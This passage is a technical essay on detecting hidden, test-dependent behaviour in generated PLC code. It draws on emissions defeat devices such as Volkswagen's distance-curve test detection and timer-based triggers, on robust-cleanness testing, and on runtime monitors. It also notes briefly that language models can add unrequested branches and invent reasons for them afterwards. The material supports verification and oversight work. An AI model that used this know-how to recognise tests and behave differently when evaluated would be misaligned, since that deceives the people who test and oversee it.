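Between 1991 and 1995, the engine software in some Cadillacs made the fuel mixture richer when the air conditioning was on. This addressed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so they never measured the richer mixture. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

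A recording of the program's inputs during that test would have shown that the air-conditioning signal never changed. An engineer checking generated code can start with the same kind of recording. SemaPLC, for example, can record a program's variables at every scan, as Tu and colleagues describe, and a short script could then list the values each variable took. The list should give ranges, because a test in which the temperature drifted between 19 and 21 °C doesn't show how the program behaves in freezing weather, even though the temperature changed.

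Here is the valve program with the longer wait for cold oil:

```
IF OilTemp < 0.0 THEN
    WaitTime := T#5s;
ELSE
    WaitTime := T#3s;
END_IF;
CloseValve := StartRequest;
CloseTimer(IN := CloseValve, PT := WaitTime);
RunPump := CloseTimer.Q;
```

The next step is to find out which outputs each variable can affect. `RunPump` gets its value from the timer, and the timer uses `WaitTime`. These are data dependences, in which one value is used to calculate another. `OilTemp` determines which line sets `WaitTime` without entering any calculation, so `WaitTime` has a control dependence on it. Tracing both kinds of dependence backwards from an output identifies everything that can influence it.

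| Variable | Values on the bench | Outputs it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| `StartRequest` | On and off | `CloseValve`, `RunPump` |
| `OilTemp` | 20 °C only | `RunPump` |
| `WaitTime` | 3 s only | `RunPump` |

Program slicing automates this. Mark Weiser introduced it in 1981, according to *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018). A slicer removes every statement that cannot affect a chosen variable at a chosen point, and the remaining program gives that variable the same values as the original. The slice for `CloseValve` is a single line, so oil temperature cannot affect the valve command. In a PLC, the slicer also has to follow stored variables from one scan to the next, because a line near the end of the program can affect a line near the start ten milliseconds later.

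The engineer then lists the branches that no test executed, here the one for cold oil, and uses a tool to find inputs that reach them. A symbolic executor finds these inputs by solving the conditions along the path. A model checker can also find them if the engineer adds the claim "this line never runs", because a counterexample to the claim is a set of inputs that runs the line. For the cold branch, either tool might return an oil temperature of −1 °C. If the checker proves the claim, the line is dead code and the engineer can delete it.

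Some paths are too complicated for a solver. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), a tool for ordinary software, sends paths with numerical conditions to a solver and paths whose conditions depend more on meaning to a language model guided by a verifier.

Once a tool has found inputs that reach a branch, the engineer can tell from those inputs which physical condition to add to the bench, in this case cold oil.

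### Explaining every unexecuted line

An engineer has to justify, test or remove each branch on the list. Aircraft software developers already work this way under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which code those tests executed. If some code didn't run, they have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing. They normally have to remove dead code. Code they have deliberately deactivated, such as an option for another aircraft model, can stay if they show that it cannot run by accident or if they test it in the configuration that uses it.

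Coverage analysis is more informative when the tests are written from the requirements. If a tester instead reads the code, sees the cold branch and writes a test to run it, the coverage figure rises and nobody asks why the branch exists. When no requirement mentions cold oil, tests written from the requirements leave the branch unexecuted, which shows that either the requirements are incomplete or the program does something nobody asked for.

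This question matters more when a language model writes the program, because the model can add branches that the user didn't request. It can also produce a plausible reason for any branch after the fact, so a justification should refer to a requirement or a measurement, such as a valve's closing time at −10 °C.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

US and European regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver followed a published speed profile, so every car tested on the same profile had driven almost the same distance at any given second. The US city cycle, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km.

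Contag and colleagues showed in 2017 how Volkswagen's engine software used this. The software stored pairs of curves for known tests. For each test $i$, the curves gave a lowest distance $L_i(t)$ and a highest distance $U_i(t)$ after $t$ seconds. As the car drove, the software checked whether the distance covered, $d(t)$, stayed between them:

$$L_i(t) \le d(t) \le U_i(t)$$

Once the car had gone outside the pair of curves for a test, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every test, it switched to its settings for normal driving. Other signs, such as the number of engine revolutions since the start, could also trigger the switch.

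The curves first appear in software from May 2007, and later versions had up to ten pairs. Four versions from late 2014 also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, which a driver on rollers has no reason to do. By then California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was undergoing an emissions test and stored the result in a variable whose name referred to an "acoustic condition". It used that variable to choose between two sets of values for fuel injection, exhaust gas recirculation and other functions. Outside the test, cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017).

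This dependence is complex but explicit. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) reduces it to a toy program with one branch, which calculates the correct dose of exhaust-cleaning fluid only if the throttle position is one of the test values. In the real software, the acoustic variable would have kept its test value throughout an official test. A regulator with the source code and a recording of that run would have found the variable on the list of unchanged variables, and slicing would have connected it to injection and exhaust recirculation. But regulators tested the car from outside, without the source code or such a recording.

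### Finding the check in compiled firmware

Contag and colleagues didn't have the source code either. They collected compiled firmware, the software installed in the engine controller, from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car-tuning enthusiasts. Their tool, CURVEDIFF, searched it using data-flow analysis.

CURVEDIFF first translates the machine code into a form that assigns each variable only once, so that every use of a value can be traced to one source. It then finds all calls to a function that reads a value off a stored curve. Engine software uses this function for many harmless purposes, so CURVEDIFF looks for two calls that take the same input but read different curves, and whose results are used in the same range check, as happens when code compares a distance with a lower and an upper limit. Finally, it extracts the two curves and checks whether a known emissions test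 fits between them. It ignores the last 10% of each test because some versions changed mode shortly before the end.

CURVEDIFF successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. That figure is a share of the software versions collected, not of cars on the road. In 333 of the 406 images, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the manufacturer had set every pair so that no trip could match. The tool also confirmed in 247 images that the acoustic variable influenced the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which is stronger evidence than the presence of the curves alone. A typical image took less than two minutes to analyse.

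Several things made this possible. All the firmware ran on one family of controllers, Bosch's EDC17, and used the same curve-reading function. Bosch's internal documents, which had leaked to tuning sites, contained diagrams of the logic and the names of its variables. Contag and colleagues studied these by hand before automating the analysis. The emissions tests were public, so they could recognise the curves. They also knew that Volkswagen had cheated and roughly what to look for.

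CURVEDIFF analyses one function at a time, so it could miss a check spread over several. It would also miss a defeat device that uses a timer instead of curves. In the Fiat 500X, which also has a Bosch controller, Contag and colleagues found by hand that the software cleaned a catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

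Program analysis can establish that behaviour depends on a condition, but usually not why. Barthe and colleagues mention an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake. Intent matters less for acceptance testing, because a plant needs protection from the behaviour either way.

### Dormant code in PLC programs

A PLC engineer with readable source code is in a better position than Contag and colleagues were, but seldom knows what to search for. A model checker can help if the dormant code breaks a general rule. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies one to malicious logic that stays dormant until a certain input or count occurs. The checker tests whether every scan finishes in time and whether the program satisfies its stated safety properties.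 If the program breaks a rule, the counterexample contains the condition that activates the code. If the rule holds, k-induction can prove it for any number of scans.

Verifiers for ladder diagrams left out the contents of function blocks when translating programs. The malicious code in a public dataset was hidden in those blocks, so the checker could not distinguish the malicious programs from the safe ones. Once the translation included those contents, the checker detected all 30 malicious programs in the dataset and proved 29 of the 30 safe ones, with no result for the last. It also detected all five versions of one program in which the trigger was disguised, while a simple search for suspicious patterns found only the undisguised one.

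The results on a water-treatment benchmark are more mixed. In one release, the checker found 149 of 150 malicious programs with a setting that approximates language features it can't translate, but only 75 with the strict setting. On a later release with nonlinear arithmetic, such as repeatedly squaring a number, the solver ran out of time and detection fell to 73 of 150.

Most of these programs freeze the controller, and a rule against freezing is easy to write. Dormant code with a subtler effect, such as running a pump at the wrong speed, would pass the check if nobody had written a rule about speed. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing a suspect program with a trusted earlier version, but leave this to future work.

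### Catching a wait that has no feedback

The original valve program, with its fixed three-second wait, has no branches, and all four of its variables changed on the bench. The procedure therefore returns an empty list, and slicing can't connect the pump to oil temperature because oil temperature isn't a variable in the program.

A simple rule can catch this kind of fault. It flags any place where the program commands an actuator, waits on a timer and then takes the next action without reading a signal that confirms the first action. A tool can check this with a slice. The slice for `RunPump` contains a timer that starts with `CloseValve`, but no input from the valve, so the rule flags it. Adding a switch on the valve removes the warning:

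```
RunPump := CloseTimer.Q AND ValveClosed;
```

The timer can then serve as a deadline instead. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a study by the research centres CERN and GSI, includes a standard block that takes a command and a feedback signal, starts a timer and reports an error if the feedback is still wrong when the time runs out. The limit in the simplified version is 400 milliseconds. If the valve program used such a block, slow oil would trigger an alarm and stop the pump.

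The rule will also raise false alarms. For example, it would flag a mixer that runs for ten minutes because the recipe requires it, even though there may be no sensor that could replace the timer. The rule can also miss faults, as in the handover program from Kim and colleagues, which read a feedback signal but misinterpreted it. It is unclear how many warnings the rule would produce on a real project, but an engineer can assess each one in a few minutes.

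With a model checker and a plant model, the engineer can search for the longest closing time at which the program is still safe, instead of checking one range of closing times. Starting from the earlier range of 2.0 to 3.5 seconds and halving it each time, the search takes about eight runs to find the limit of 3.0 seconds to within 10 milliseconds. The engineer can then ask a maintenance technician whether the valve ever takes longer than that to close. The technician doesn't have to read any code, and nobody has to have thought of oil temperature beforehand.

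### Faults of timing and trust in real programs

A timing fault of this kind occurred on a small but realistic assembly line for model cars. After a robot placed a part on a pallet, it switched on a signal for half a second. The PLC released the pallet only if that signal was on and the system had finished updating the part's electronic tag. This worked until someone increased the robot's speed. The signal then ended before the update did, so the pallet never left and new ones kept arriving behind it.

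*Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code in Real-World Plants*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presents VetPLC, a tool built to find such faults. VetPLC analyzes the PLC and robot code to work out which events cause which and to extract time limits such as the half-second. It then takes the durations of physical steps from recordings of the plant. It combines these into sequences of events with realistic timing, runs the program on them and checks safety rules that experts have written. The timing matters because the same order of events can be safe at one speed and unsafe at another. On ten scenarios from two test lines, VetPLC found faults that the developers had left in the code by mistake.

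Realistic timing reduces false alarms, but it limits the search to durations the plant has already produced. In *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*, Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of limit, arguing that earlier work wrongly dismissed errors that need a physically "impossible" reading, since sensors can fail or an attacker can manipulate them.

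The tool Ta'veren looks for programs that rely too heavily on their sensors. In one example, a pump starts filling a tank when the low-level sensor switches on and stops when the high-level sensor does. The program never checks the high-level sensor before restarting the pump, so a faulty low-level sensor can make the tank overflow. The assumption that the low-level sensor works does not appear in any line of code. Ta'veren finds it by reconstructing the program's states and transitions, adding a model of the surroundings and checking safety rules that the user supplies. It found 17 such faults in 22 compiled PLC programs.

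Both VetPLC and Ta'veren depend on someone writing the right safety rules. Neither Dong and colleagues' dataset nor Dantas and colleagues' shows how often language models write code with such faults.

### Where program analysis stops working

Compiled code is much harder to analyse than source code. *PLC-Bin2Src* (2026) explains that a compiler adds wrappers, temporary values and scheduling code, which scatter the original logic over many functions. Formats also differ between vendors, and Ta'veren doesn't handle the proprietary formats of Siemens and Rockwell, two of the largest PLC makers. The owner of a generated program normally has its source, but the program may call closed-source library blocks. In the CERN and GSI study, the feedback block was closed, so the team had to write its own version from the documentation and simulations. The fuller version took about 100 lines, and any proof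 depends on its accuracy.

Some branches run only after many scans. Suppose a program changes its behaviour after 10,000 starts. At one start a minute and 100 scans a second, that takes 60 million scans, far more than a checker can work through one at a time. If an engineer lets the counter begin at any value, the checker reaches the branch immediately. This causes more false alarms, because the checker may combine that counter value with values of other variables that never occur alongside it.

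Whether a given line of a program can run is an undecidable problem, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every possible program. A PLC has finite memory, so a tool could in principle try every state, but 100 variables of 32 bits each have $2^{3200}$ possible combinations of values. A tool will therefore sometimes return no answer for a branch, and an engineer should treat that branch as unexplained until someone has examined it.

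For a trained neural network, slicing is of little use because almost every input can affect every output. Engineers can use sensitivity analysis instead, which measures how much the output $u$ changes when one input $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

The measured sensitivity holds only near the point where it was measured. Suppose one unit in the network calculates $\max(0, -T)$ from the oil temperature $T$ in °C. At 20 °C its output is zero and small temperature changes don't affect it, so the unit adds nothing to the sensitivity. At −10 °C its output is 10 and changes by one with every degree.

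A network's response to an input can also be one that training never shaped. If the temperature was always 20 °C in training, and the developers had scaled that value to zero, a basic training method would never adjust the weights on that input. They would keep their random starting values, so the network's response to cold would be arbitrary.

Engineers can look for this by changing only the temperature in each recorded situation. Testing 10,000 situations at every whole degree from −30 to 40 °C takes 710,000 calculations, which a computer can do quickly for a small network. A large change in the output is a clear warning, but a small change is weaker evidence that temperature doesn't matter than an empty slice would be, because the network may still respond strongly when temperature and another input are both unusual. If the network has no temperature input, engineers can't run this test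 and are in the same position as with the three-second wait.

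## Can testing from outside reveal that dependence?

Testing from outside means changing the conditions around the controller and plant and comparing the results, without reading any code. For example, an engineer can cool the oil and see when the pump starts, even if the controller has no temperature input. The method works equally well for a neural network, a Structured Text program or a closed-source library block. The engineer has to decide which conditions to change and how large a change in behaviour counts as a fault.

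### Comparing one run with another

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, base their tests on a property called robust cleanness. A system that behaves well in a standard test should behave almost as well in conditions close to that test. To make this exact, someone has to specify:

- the standard inputs, which are the input sequences of the standard test
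- an input distance $d_{\text{in}}$, which measures how far another input is from the standard one at each moment
- an output distance $d_{\text{out}}$, which does the same for the outputs
- a tolerance $\kappa_i$, the largest input distance at which the rule applies
- a tolerance $\kappa_o$, the largest output distance that the rule permits.

Let $i$ be a standard input sequence with outputs $o$, and let $i'$ be any other input sequence with outputs $o'$. If the system always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, it is robustly clean when, at every step $k$,

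$$d_{\text{in}}(i_j, i'_j) \le \kappa_i \ \text{ for all } j \le k \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{out}}(o_k, o'_k) \le \kappa_o$$

Once an input has strayed further than $\kappa_i$, the rule no longer applies to the rest of that run.

Robust cleanness always concerns a pair of runs, whereas a single run can break an ordinary safety rule such as "the pump never runs while the valve is open". The standard run determines which outputs are acceptable in the other run, which is useful when nobody has written a requirement for the new condition.

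We can treat the valve program with the fixed three-second wait and the valve as one system, with oil temperature as an input. The output is the number of seconds the pump runs before the valve has closed, which is zero in the standard test at 20 °C. At −10 °C the valve takes 3.5 seconds to close, so the output is 0.5 seconds. If $\kappa_i$ is 30 °C and $\kappa_o$ is 0.2 seconds, the system is not robustly clean.

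The program alone would pass, because it receives the same start request and sends the same commands at both temperatures. The result also depends on $\kappa_i$, since a value of 15 °C would limit the comparison to oil no colder than 5 °C, where the program works.

No finite set of tests can prove robust cleanness for a system whose inputs vary continuously, because a fault might appear only between two tested temperatures. If random variation means the same inputs can lead to several outputs, the full definition requires every possible output of either run to have a close match among the possible outputs of the other. A match that the tester hasn't seen may be impossible, or may just not have occurred yet. A failed test does show that the system breaks the rule, provided that the recorded standard behaviour includes everything the system can do in the standard test.

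### A diesel car on rollers

Biewer and colleagues use the tolerances and a recording of the standard test to work out which outputs a robustly clean system could produce after any sequence of inputs. Their software then chooses new inputs and checks whether the real system's outputs are among them. For a car, the software generates a speed profile in advance and a person drives it. The software evaluates the run using the speeds the car actually reached, since no driver follows a profile perfectly.

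They tested a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia on a dynamometer. The standard test was the 1,180-second New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the official European test when the Volkswagen scandal broke. They measured input distance as the difference in speed and set $\kappa_i$ to 15 km/h. The output was average nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions, with $\kappa_o$ set to 180 mg/km.

One new profile had stronger acceleration at four points, 1.5 m/s² instead of 0.94. The other added a wave to the standard speed $v(t)$ in km/h:

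$$v'(t) = \max\big(0,\; v(t) + 5\sin(0.5\,t)\big)$$

This takes the car up to 5 km/h above and below the standard speed about every 13 seconds.

| Profile | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from standard | CO₂ (g/km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 180 | | 189 | |
| Stronger acceleration | 204 | 24 | 186 | Pass |
| Added wave | 584 | 404 | 182 | Fail |

The wave more than tripled the NOx emissions. The car produced slightly less carbon dioxide than in the standard test, so burning more fuel doesn't explain the increase. The verdict doesn't depend much on the tolerance, because any $\kappa_o$ below 404 mg/km would have given the same result.

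The cause is less certain. The software might have detected the standard profile, or the exhaust gas recirculation might have worked poorly when the speed changed constantly. The car also emitted more than twice the official limit of 80 mg/km in the standard test, which Biewer and colleagues attribute to a probable lack of calibration and of the manufacturer's usual optimisations. They give one result for each profile, so it is unclear how much emissions would vary between repeat drives of the same profile.

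Their input distance counts only speed. A run at the standard speeds in freezing air would therefore have a distance of zero, and the definition would allow no extra emissions for the cold. A fair test for dependence on temperature has to include temperature in the distance.

### Searching recorded trips for a bad profile

The 2019 method doesn't determine which of the many permitted profiles to drive. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) choose one using the kind of optimising search that falsification tools use on neural-network controllers. Because the search can take hundreds of attempts, they run it on a model of the car built from trips on public roads. For any speed and acceleration, the model predicts the average NOx recorded within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of those values.

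They applied this to an Audi A6 from 2020 and its 2021 successor, with $\kappa_i$ again at 15 km/h. For the older car, the model predicted 86 mg/km on the standard cycle and 182 mg/km on the worst profile the search found. The difference of 96 mg/km exceeded the chosen $\kappa_o$ of 88 mg/km. For the newer car, the prediction rose from 9 to only 11 mg/km even after 100 searches, an increase far below the tolerance of 40 mg/km.

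These are predictions, and the team left testing the profiles on a real car to future work. Both figures for each car come from road data, so the comparison includes no dynamometer measurements. The model also gives the same prediction for a given speed and acceleration whatever happened earlier in the trip. It can therefore find driving that produces high emissions, but it can't represent software that recognises a test from the distance covered or the time since the engine started.

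The plan for using the model is still useful. Engineers would record a system in normal use, learn a model from the recordings, search the model for a case that fails, and try that case on the real system. If the real system passes, they would use the new recording to improve the model and search again.

### Isolating a trigger in two Mercedes cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, has a more practical method for finding what triggers high emissions. Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), in *Catching defeat devices*, set out seven steps:

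1. Select a car, preferably a model with high emissions in roadside measurements or earlier tests.
2. Confirm that it has high emissions on the road and low ones in the official test.
3. Fit instruments that can help to explain the difference.
4. Test on the road, moving gradually towards laboratory conditions.
5. Test in the laboratory, moving gradually towards road conditions.
6. Compare the results with how the emission controls should work.
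7. Ask the manufacturer for an explanation, which only official agencies have the power to demand.

In step 2, they drive on the road first, in case the laboratory test switches on a mode that lasts into the next drive. In step 3, they measure NOx both before and after the exhaust treatment to separate changes in the engine from changes in the treatment. In steps 4 and 5, they try to change one condition at a time so they can tell which one affected the emissions. TNO (2018), a Dutch research organisation, compared emissions on two driving cycles but couldn't conclude that the car recognised the official cycle, because the dynamometer settings for the car's mass and resistance also differed.

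Bernard and colleagues tried the method on two diesel Mercedes-Benz cars, a C200 and a C180. The table combines their results with figures from ICCT's *A step-by-step methodology for vehicle testing to catch defeat devices* (2019).

| Car | Test | NOx as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| C200 | Official test, cold start, 23 °C | 0.85 |
| C200 | Same, with air conditioning on | 1.5 |
| C200 | Official cycle, hot start, 23 °C | 2.6 |
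| C200 | Official cycle on a track, hot start, 16 °C | 3.3 |
| C180 | Different urban cycle, hot start, 23 °C | 9.9 |
| C180 | Same, 12 °C | 16 |
| C180 | Same, 0 °C | 20 |

The hot-start result is suspicious even without an agreed tolerance. A warm catalyst can start cleaning the exhaust immediately, so emissions should fall. In US tests of 30 diesel cars, emissions after a hot start averaged 15% of those after a cold start, but the C200's emissions tripled.

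The C200 repeated the same lap of a test track 14 times. It recirculated 36–37% of its exhaust gas on the second and third laps, but only about 20% from the fifth lap, when it had been driven for roughly the length of the official test. Bernard and colleagues suspect a timer, as well as changes based on engine temperature and on outside temperatures around 12 °C.

When the testers prepared the C200 differently on the day before the official test, its emissions rose to about five times the limit. This was one of the strangest results, but it remains unconfirmed because they couldn't get the dynamometer again to repeat the run. Later evidence makes the general suspicion more plausible. The ICCT reports that in 2018 Germany's vehicle regulator found what it considered five illegal defeat devices in a Mercedes van with a similar engine. Mercedes denied wrongdoing.

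Bernard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that closely resembles the valve example. Researchers ran the official test cycle on a diesel car, starting with the oil at different temperatures. The car met the emissions limit only when the oil was within the official test's temperature range, and failed when the oil was colder or hotter.

Testers can get more evidence by returning to the standard conditions after each change. If emissions stay high, the software is reacting to something that happened earlier. Bernard and colleagues consider this a clear sign of a defeat device when the effect lasts. An engineer can do the same on a PLC bench by rerunning the standard test after a cold test, without restarting the controller.

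Shorter test programmes are less conclusive. After the Volkswagen scandal, France, Britain and Germany used protocols of three, seven and eight tests respectively. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* describes these protocols as useful for choosing cars to investigate further, but not enough to prove or disprove that a car has a defeat device.

### Learning what separates the bench from the plant

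These tests depend on someone thinking of the right conditions to vary, and recordings from the plant could help. An engineer could record the same signals on the bench and in service, label each run "bench" or "field", and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell them apart. The signals the classifier relies on would show which conditions to vary next. None of the PLC studies described so far tested this method, so it remains a proposal for generated control logic. The 2023 work by Biewer and colleagues also starts from recordings of normal use, but uses them to train a model that predicts outputs.

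Suppose the engineer has 1,000 bench starts with oil between 19 and 21 °C, and 1,000 field starts from a whole year, of which 100 fall in that range. A classifier that labels every start inside the range "bench" and every other start "field" gets 1,900 of the 2,000 right, or 95%. The engineer adds oil temperature to the list, then removes it from the data and trains again, because one strong difference can hide weaker ones. The next classifier might rely on supply pressure, and the one after that on late messages.

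The process can stop when the classifier's accuracy on new runs is close to 50%, no better than guessing. Starts from the same day should all go into either the training set or the test set, because they resemble one another and splitting them would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

The original valve program has no thermometer, but the plant may still log a position switch on the valve. Those records would show that the valve takes up to 3.5 seconds to close in the field, compared with 2.0 seconds on the bench, and the engineer could then ask what slows it down.

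The method is also relevant to deliberate dependence, because a program can use the same differences to recognise the bench. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between bench and field runs, which is 0 if the signals have the same distribution and 1 if the two sets never overlap. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

For any event $E$ that depends only on the recorded signals,

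$$\big|P_{\text{field}}(E) - P_{\text{bench}}(E)\big| \le D$$

If the best possible accuracy is 51%, then $D$ is 0.02. A hidden branch that never runs on the bench could then run in at most 2% of field runs, provided the recordings include everything the program reads during each run. Those runs could still include every start with oil below freezing. A trained classifier may also fall short of the best possible accuracy, so a result of 51% doesn't prove that $D$ is this small.

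The engineer should remove differences that are irrelevant to the plant, such as file names or the way two loggers round their timestamps. Sensor noise should stay in the data, since the program receives it too. The classifier can't detect a condition that doesn't affect any recorded signal. It also needs field data, which for a new program could come from the plant's operation under the old program.

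### Triggers that need several conditions at once

Changing one condition at a time works well when a system behaves properly only while every condition matches the test, because any single change can then expose the dependence. It works badly when a fault appears only under several unusual conditions at once. If a program fails only when the oil is cold, a valve is worn and a message is late, all at once, three tests that each change one of these will all pass.

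Bernard and colleagues combined several changes in one run to save time. Before or during an official test of the C200, they engaged reverse gear, moved the steering wheel, closed the rear hatch, buckled the seat belt and disconnected the diagnostic port. The car emitted 0.077 g/km, compared with 0.068 in the standard version of the test and a limit of 0.080. This makes it unlikely that any one of these changes triggers high emissions, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that needs a combination they didn't test, such as a buckled belt and an open hatch.

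Random tests can vary every condition each time. Suppose a fault needs $k$ conditions, and each test independently puts condition $j$ in the triggering range with probability $p_j$. The chance that $n$ tests produce the combination at least once is

$$P = 1 - \Big(1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j\Big)^{n}$$

If three independent conditions each occur in 10% of tests, all three occur together in one test in 1,000 on average. A thousand tests have a 63% chance of producing the combination at least once. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 tests, which take 50 hours at one minute each. With six such conditions, a 95% chance requires about three million tests, which take nearly six years.

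If the bench holds one of the conditions at a value outside the triggering range, its probability is zero. The product is then zero as well, so

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0)^n = 0$$

for any number of tests. A million random combinations of load, wear and message delay at 20 °C can't reveal a fault that also needs cold oil. It is therefore more important to make every condition on the list vary at least a little into its unusual range than to run more tests with the conditions that already vary.

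Once a random test has failed, changing one condition at a time becomes useful again. Suppose the test changed 20 conditions and fails repeatably. The engineer can run it 20 more times, each time returning one condition to its normal bench value. If the failure needs exactly three of the changed conditions, it disappears only in the three runs that reset one of them, so the engineer can identify all three.

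### Who sets the tolerances?

Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish the tolerances for robust cleanness or that authorities could set them. A manufacturer has an incentive to choose a small $\kappa_i$ and a large $\kappa_o$ because these make the test easier to pass. The owner of an industrial plant bears the consequences of a failure and is better placed to choose. The owner can use the plant's records to set the range for $\kappa_i$ and the physical safety margin to set $\kappa_o$.

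Measuring the wrong output can do more harm than choosing the wrong tolerance. If a tester measures how long the valve program waits, the version that waits longer for cold oil can fail the test, just as it would score lower in a comparison with a reference program. The tester can avoid this by measuring whether the pump runs before the valve has closed.

Some changes in behaviour are legitimate. Barthe and colleagues give the example of a battery that refuses an unusually high current from another maker's charger but accepts it from its own maker's, with which it can use a protocol that makes fast charging safe. Diesel cars occasionally burn soot out of their filters, which can raise emissions in one test and not the next. Bernard and colleagues had to rule out this filter cleaning before treating their unrepeated C200 result as suspicious.

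A fixed tolerance also makes no distinction between a small change in conditions and one just inside the limit. The 2023 work by Biewer and colleagues includes a variant called func-cleanness, in which the permitted output distance depends on the input distance through a function $f$:

$$d_{\text{out}}(o_k, o'_k) \le f\big(d_{\text{in}}(i_k, i'_k)\big)$$

For the valve's closing time, $f(d) = 0.06\,d$ would allow an extra 0.06 seconds for each degree away from 20 °C. The valve normally slows by 0.05 seconds per degree, so ordinary cold would not trigger an alarm, but an extra second of closing time at 15 °C would.

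Someone still has to judge the reasons for a change. European regulators often accepted carmakers' claims that they had to reduce emission control in cold weather to protect the engine. The EU's highest court narrowed that exception in 2020 to immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while driving, and in 2022 it excluded devices that operate for most of the year in normal driving, according to the ICCT. The ICCT then used manufacturers' statements to identify 66 models with strategies it considers prohibited under these rulings. Of those models, 48 reduced or switched off emission control at low outside temperatures.

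Bernard and colleagues propose that a protective change should depend on the physical quantity that creates the risk. Condensation in an engine depends on the temperature in the intake manifold, so software that reduces exhaust recirculation because the outside air is cold may do so when the engine is warm enough not to need the protection. For the valve, a longer wait based on oil temperature is easier to justify than one based on the month.

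## How is generated logic brought into service and kept within tested conditions?

However carefully engineers choose their tests, a program will eventually encounter plant conditions that nobody tested. Engineers can limit the harm by giving the program control in stages and by installing a simpler system that takes over when the plant nears an unsafe state.

### From shadow running to full control

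In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the new program receives live sensor readings and calculates commands, but the existing controller still runs the plant. Engineers record both sets of commands and compare them.

Suppose the valve program with the three-second wait runs in shadow mode beside an older program that waits five seconds. On a January morning at −10 °C, the records show that the new program commanded the pump to start after 3.0 seconds, but the valve took 3.5 seconds to close. The engineer has found the fault without endangering the pump, but only because the trial included a freezing morning and the plant logged the valve's position.

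Shadow mode can't show how the program's own commands would affect the plant. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses a similar set-up, called "advisor mode", with recorded production batches. The controller recommends an action at each step, but the simulation moves to the next recorded state regardless of the advice, so a pressure surge that the advice would have caused does not appear.

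Some programs also behave differently in shadow mode because they can't correct the errors they measure. A proportional-integral controller, for example, adds up past errors. If the old controller holds the tank one point below the new controller's setpoint, that sum keeps growing and the new controller's commands drift away from sensible values. Engineers have to limit or reset the sum during the trial.

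In the second stage, operators see the program's commands and decide whether to carry them out, as they did at Yokkaichi when they entered the AI's valve settings by hand. Experienced staff may object for reasons that nobody put in the specification. But when they reject a command, nobody sees what it would have done. This stage also can't test a program that has to react within milliseconds, because an operator may need a minute to approve each command.

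The program then controls the plant within narrow limits, such as moving a valve no more than five percentage points from the old controller's setting. This first closed-loop test on the real plant can reveal oscillation, unexpected delays and conflicts with other controllers, but not problems with the large movements that the limits prevent. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) reports that the AI at the Fadhili gas plant controlled the core process only at the end of the phased introduction.

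Full authority removes the limits on a program, but the program is still untested in conditions that did not occur during its trial. *BALLAST* (2026), which proposes a defence against cyberattacks on industrial controls, suggests 14 days in shadow mode and 14 days with conservative limits before full operation at a new facility. At 20 starts a day, a trial of the valve program on that timetable would include 560 starts. If 2% of the year's starts took place with the oil below freezing, all of them in three winter months, a trial in January would include about 45 of those starts and a trial in June would include none.

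Engineers can give the program control only in conditions where it has been tested, instead of handing over control on a set date. After a summer trial, for example, the program could have full control when the oil is at 5 °C or warmer and return to shadow mode when it is colder. The first winter would then provide test data while the old controller ran the plant. The owner has to keep the old controller in working order through that winter.

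### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance adds a monitor and a backup controller to the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies a well-known version called Simplex to learned controllers. It works in four steps:

1. The main controller calculates a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the plant safe if the main controller stayed in charge until the next check.
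3. If so, the command goes to the plant. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
4. Once the plant is well away from danger, the monitor can return control to the main controller.

The backup can do less than the main controller. For a tank, it may only have to close the inlet valve, which takes so little code that engineers can check it thoroughly.

The monitor must be given the recoverable set, which contains all the states from which the backup can still prevent harm. This set is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a tank at 89% is below its 90% limit, but it can still reach that limit if the inlet valve takes two seconds to close.

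### A switching rule for a tank

For example, the level in a small tank must stay below 90%. With the inlet valve open, the level rises by $r = 4$ percentage points per second. The valve takes $t_c$ seconds to close and lets water in at almost the full rate until it is shut. The monitor checks the level every $\Delta = 0.5$ seconds.

If the backup starts closing the valve at level $x$, the level can rise by another $r\,t_c$. The recoverable set is therefore

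$$x < 90 - r\,t_c$$

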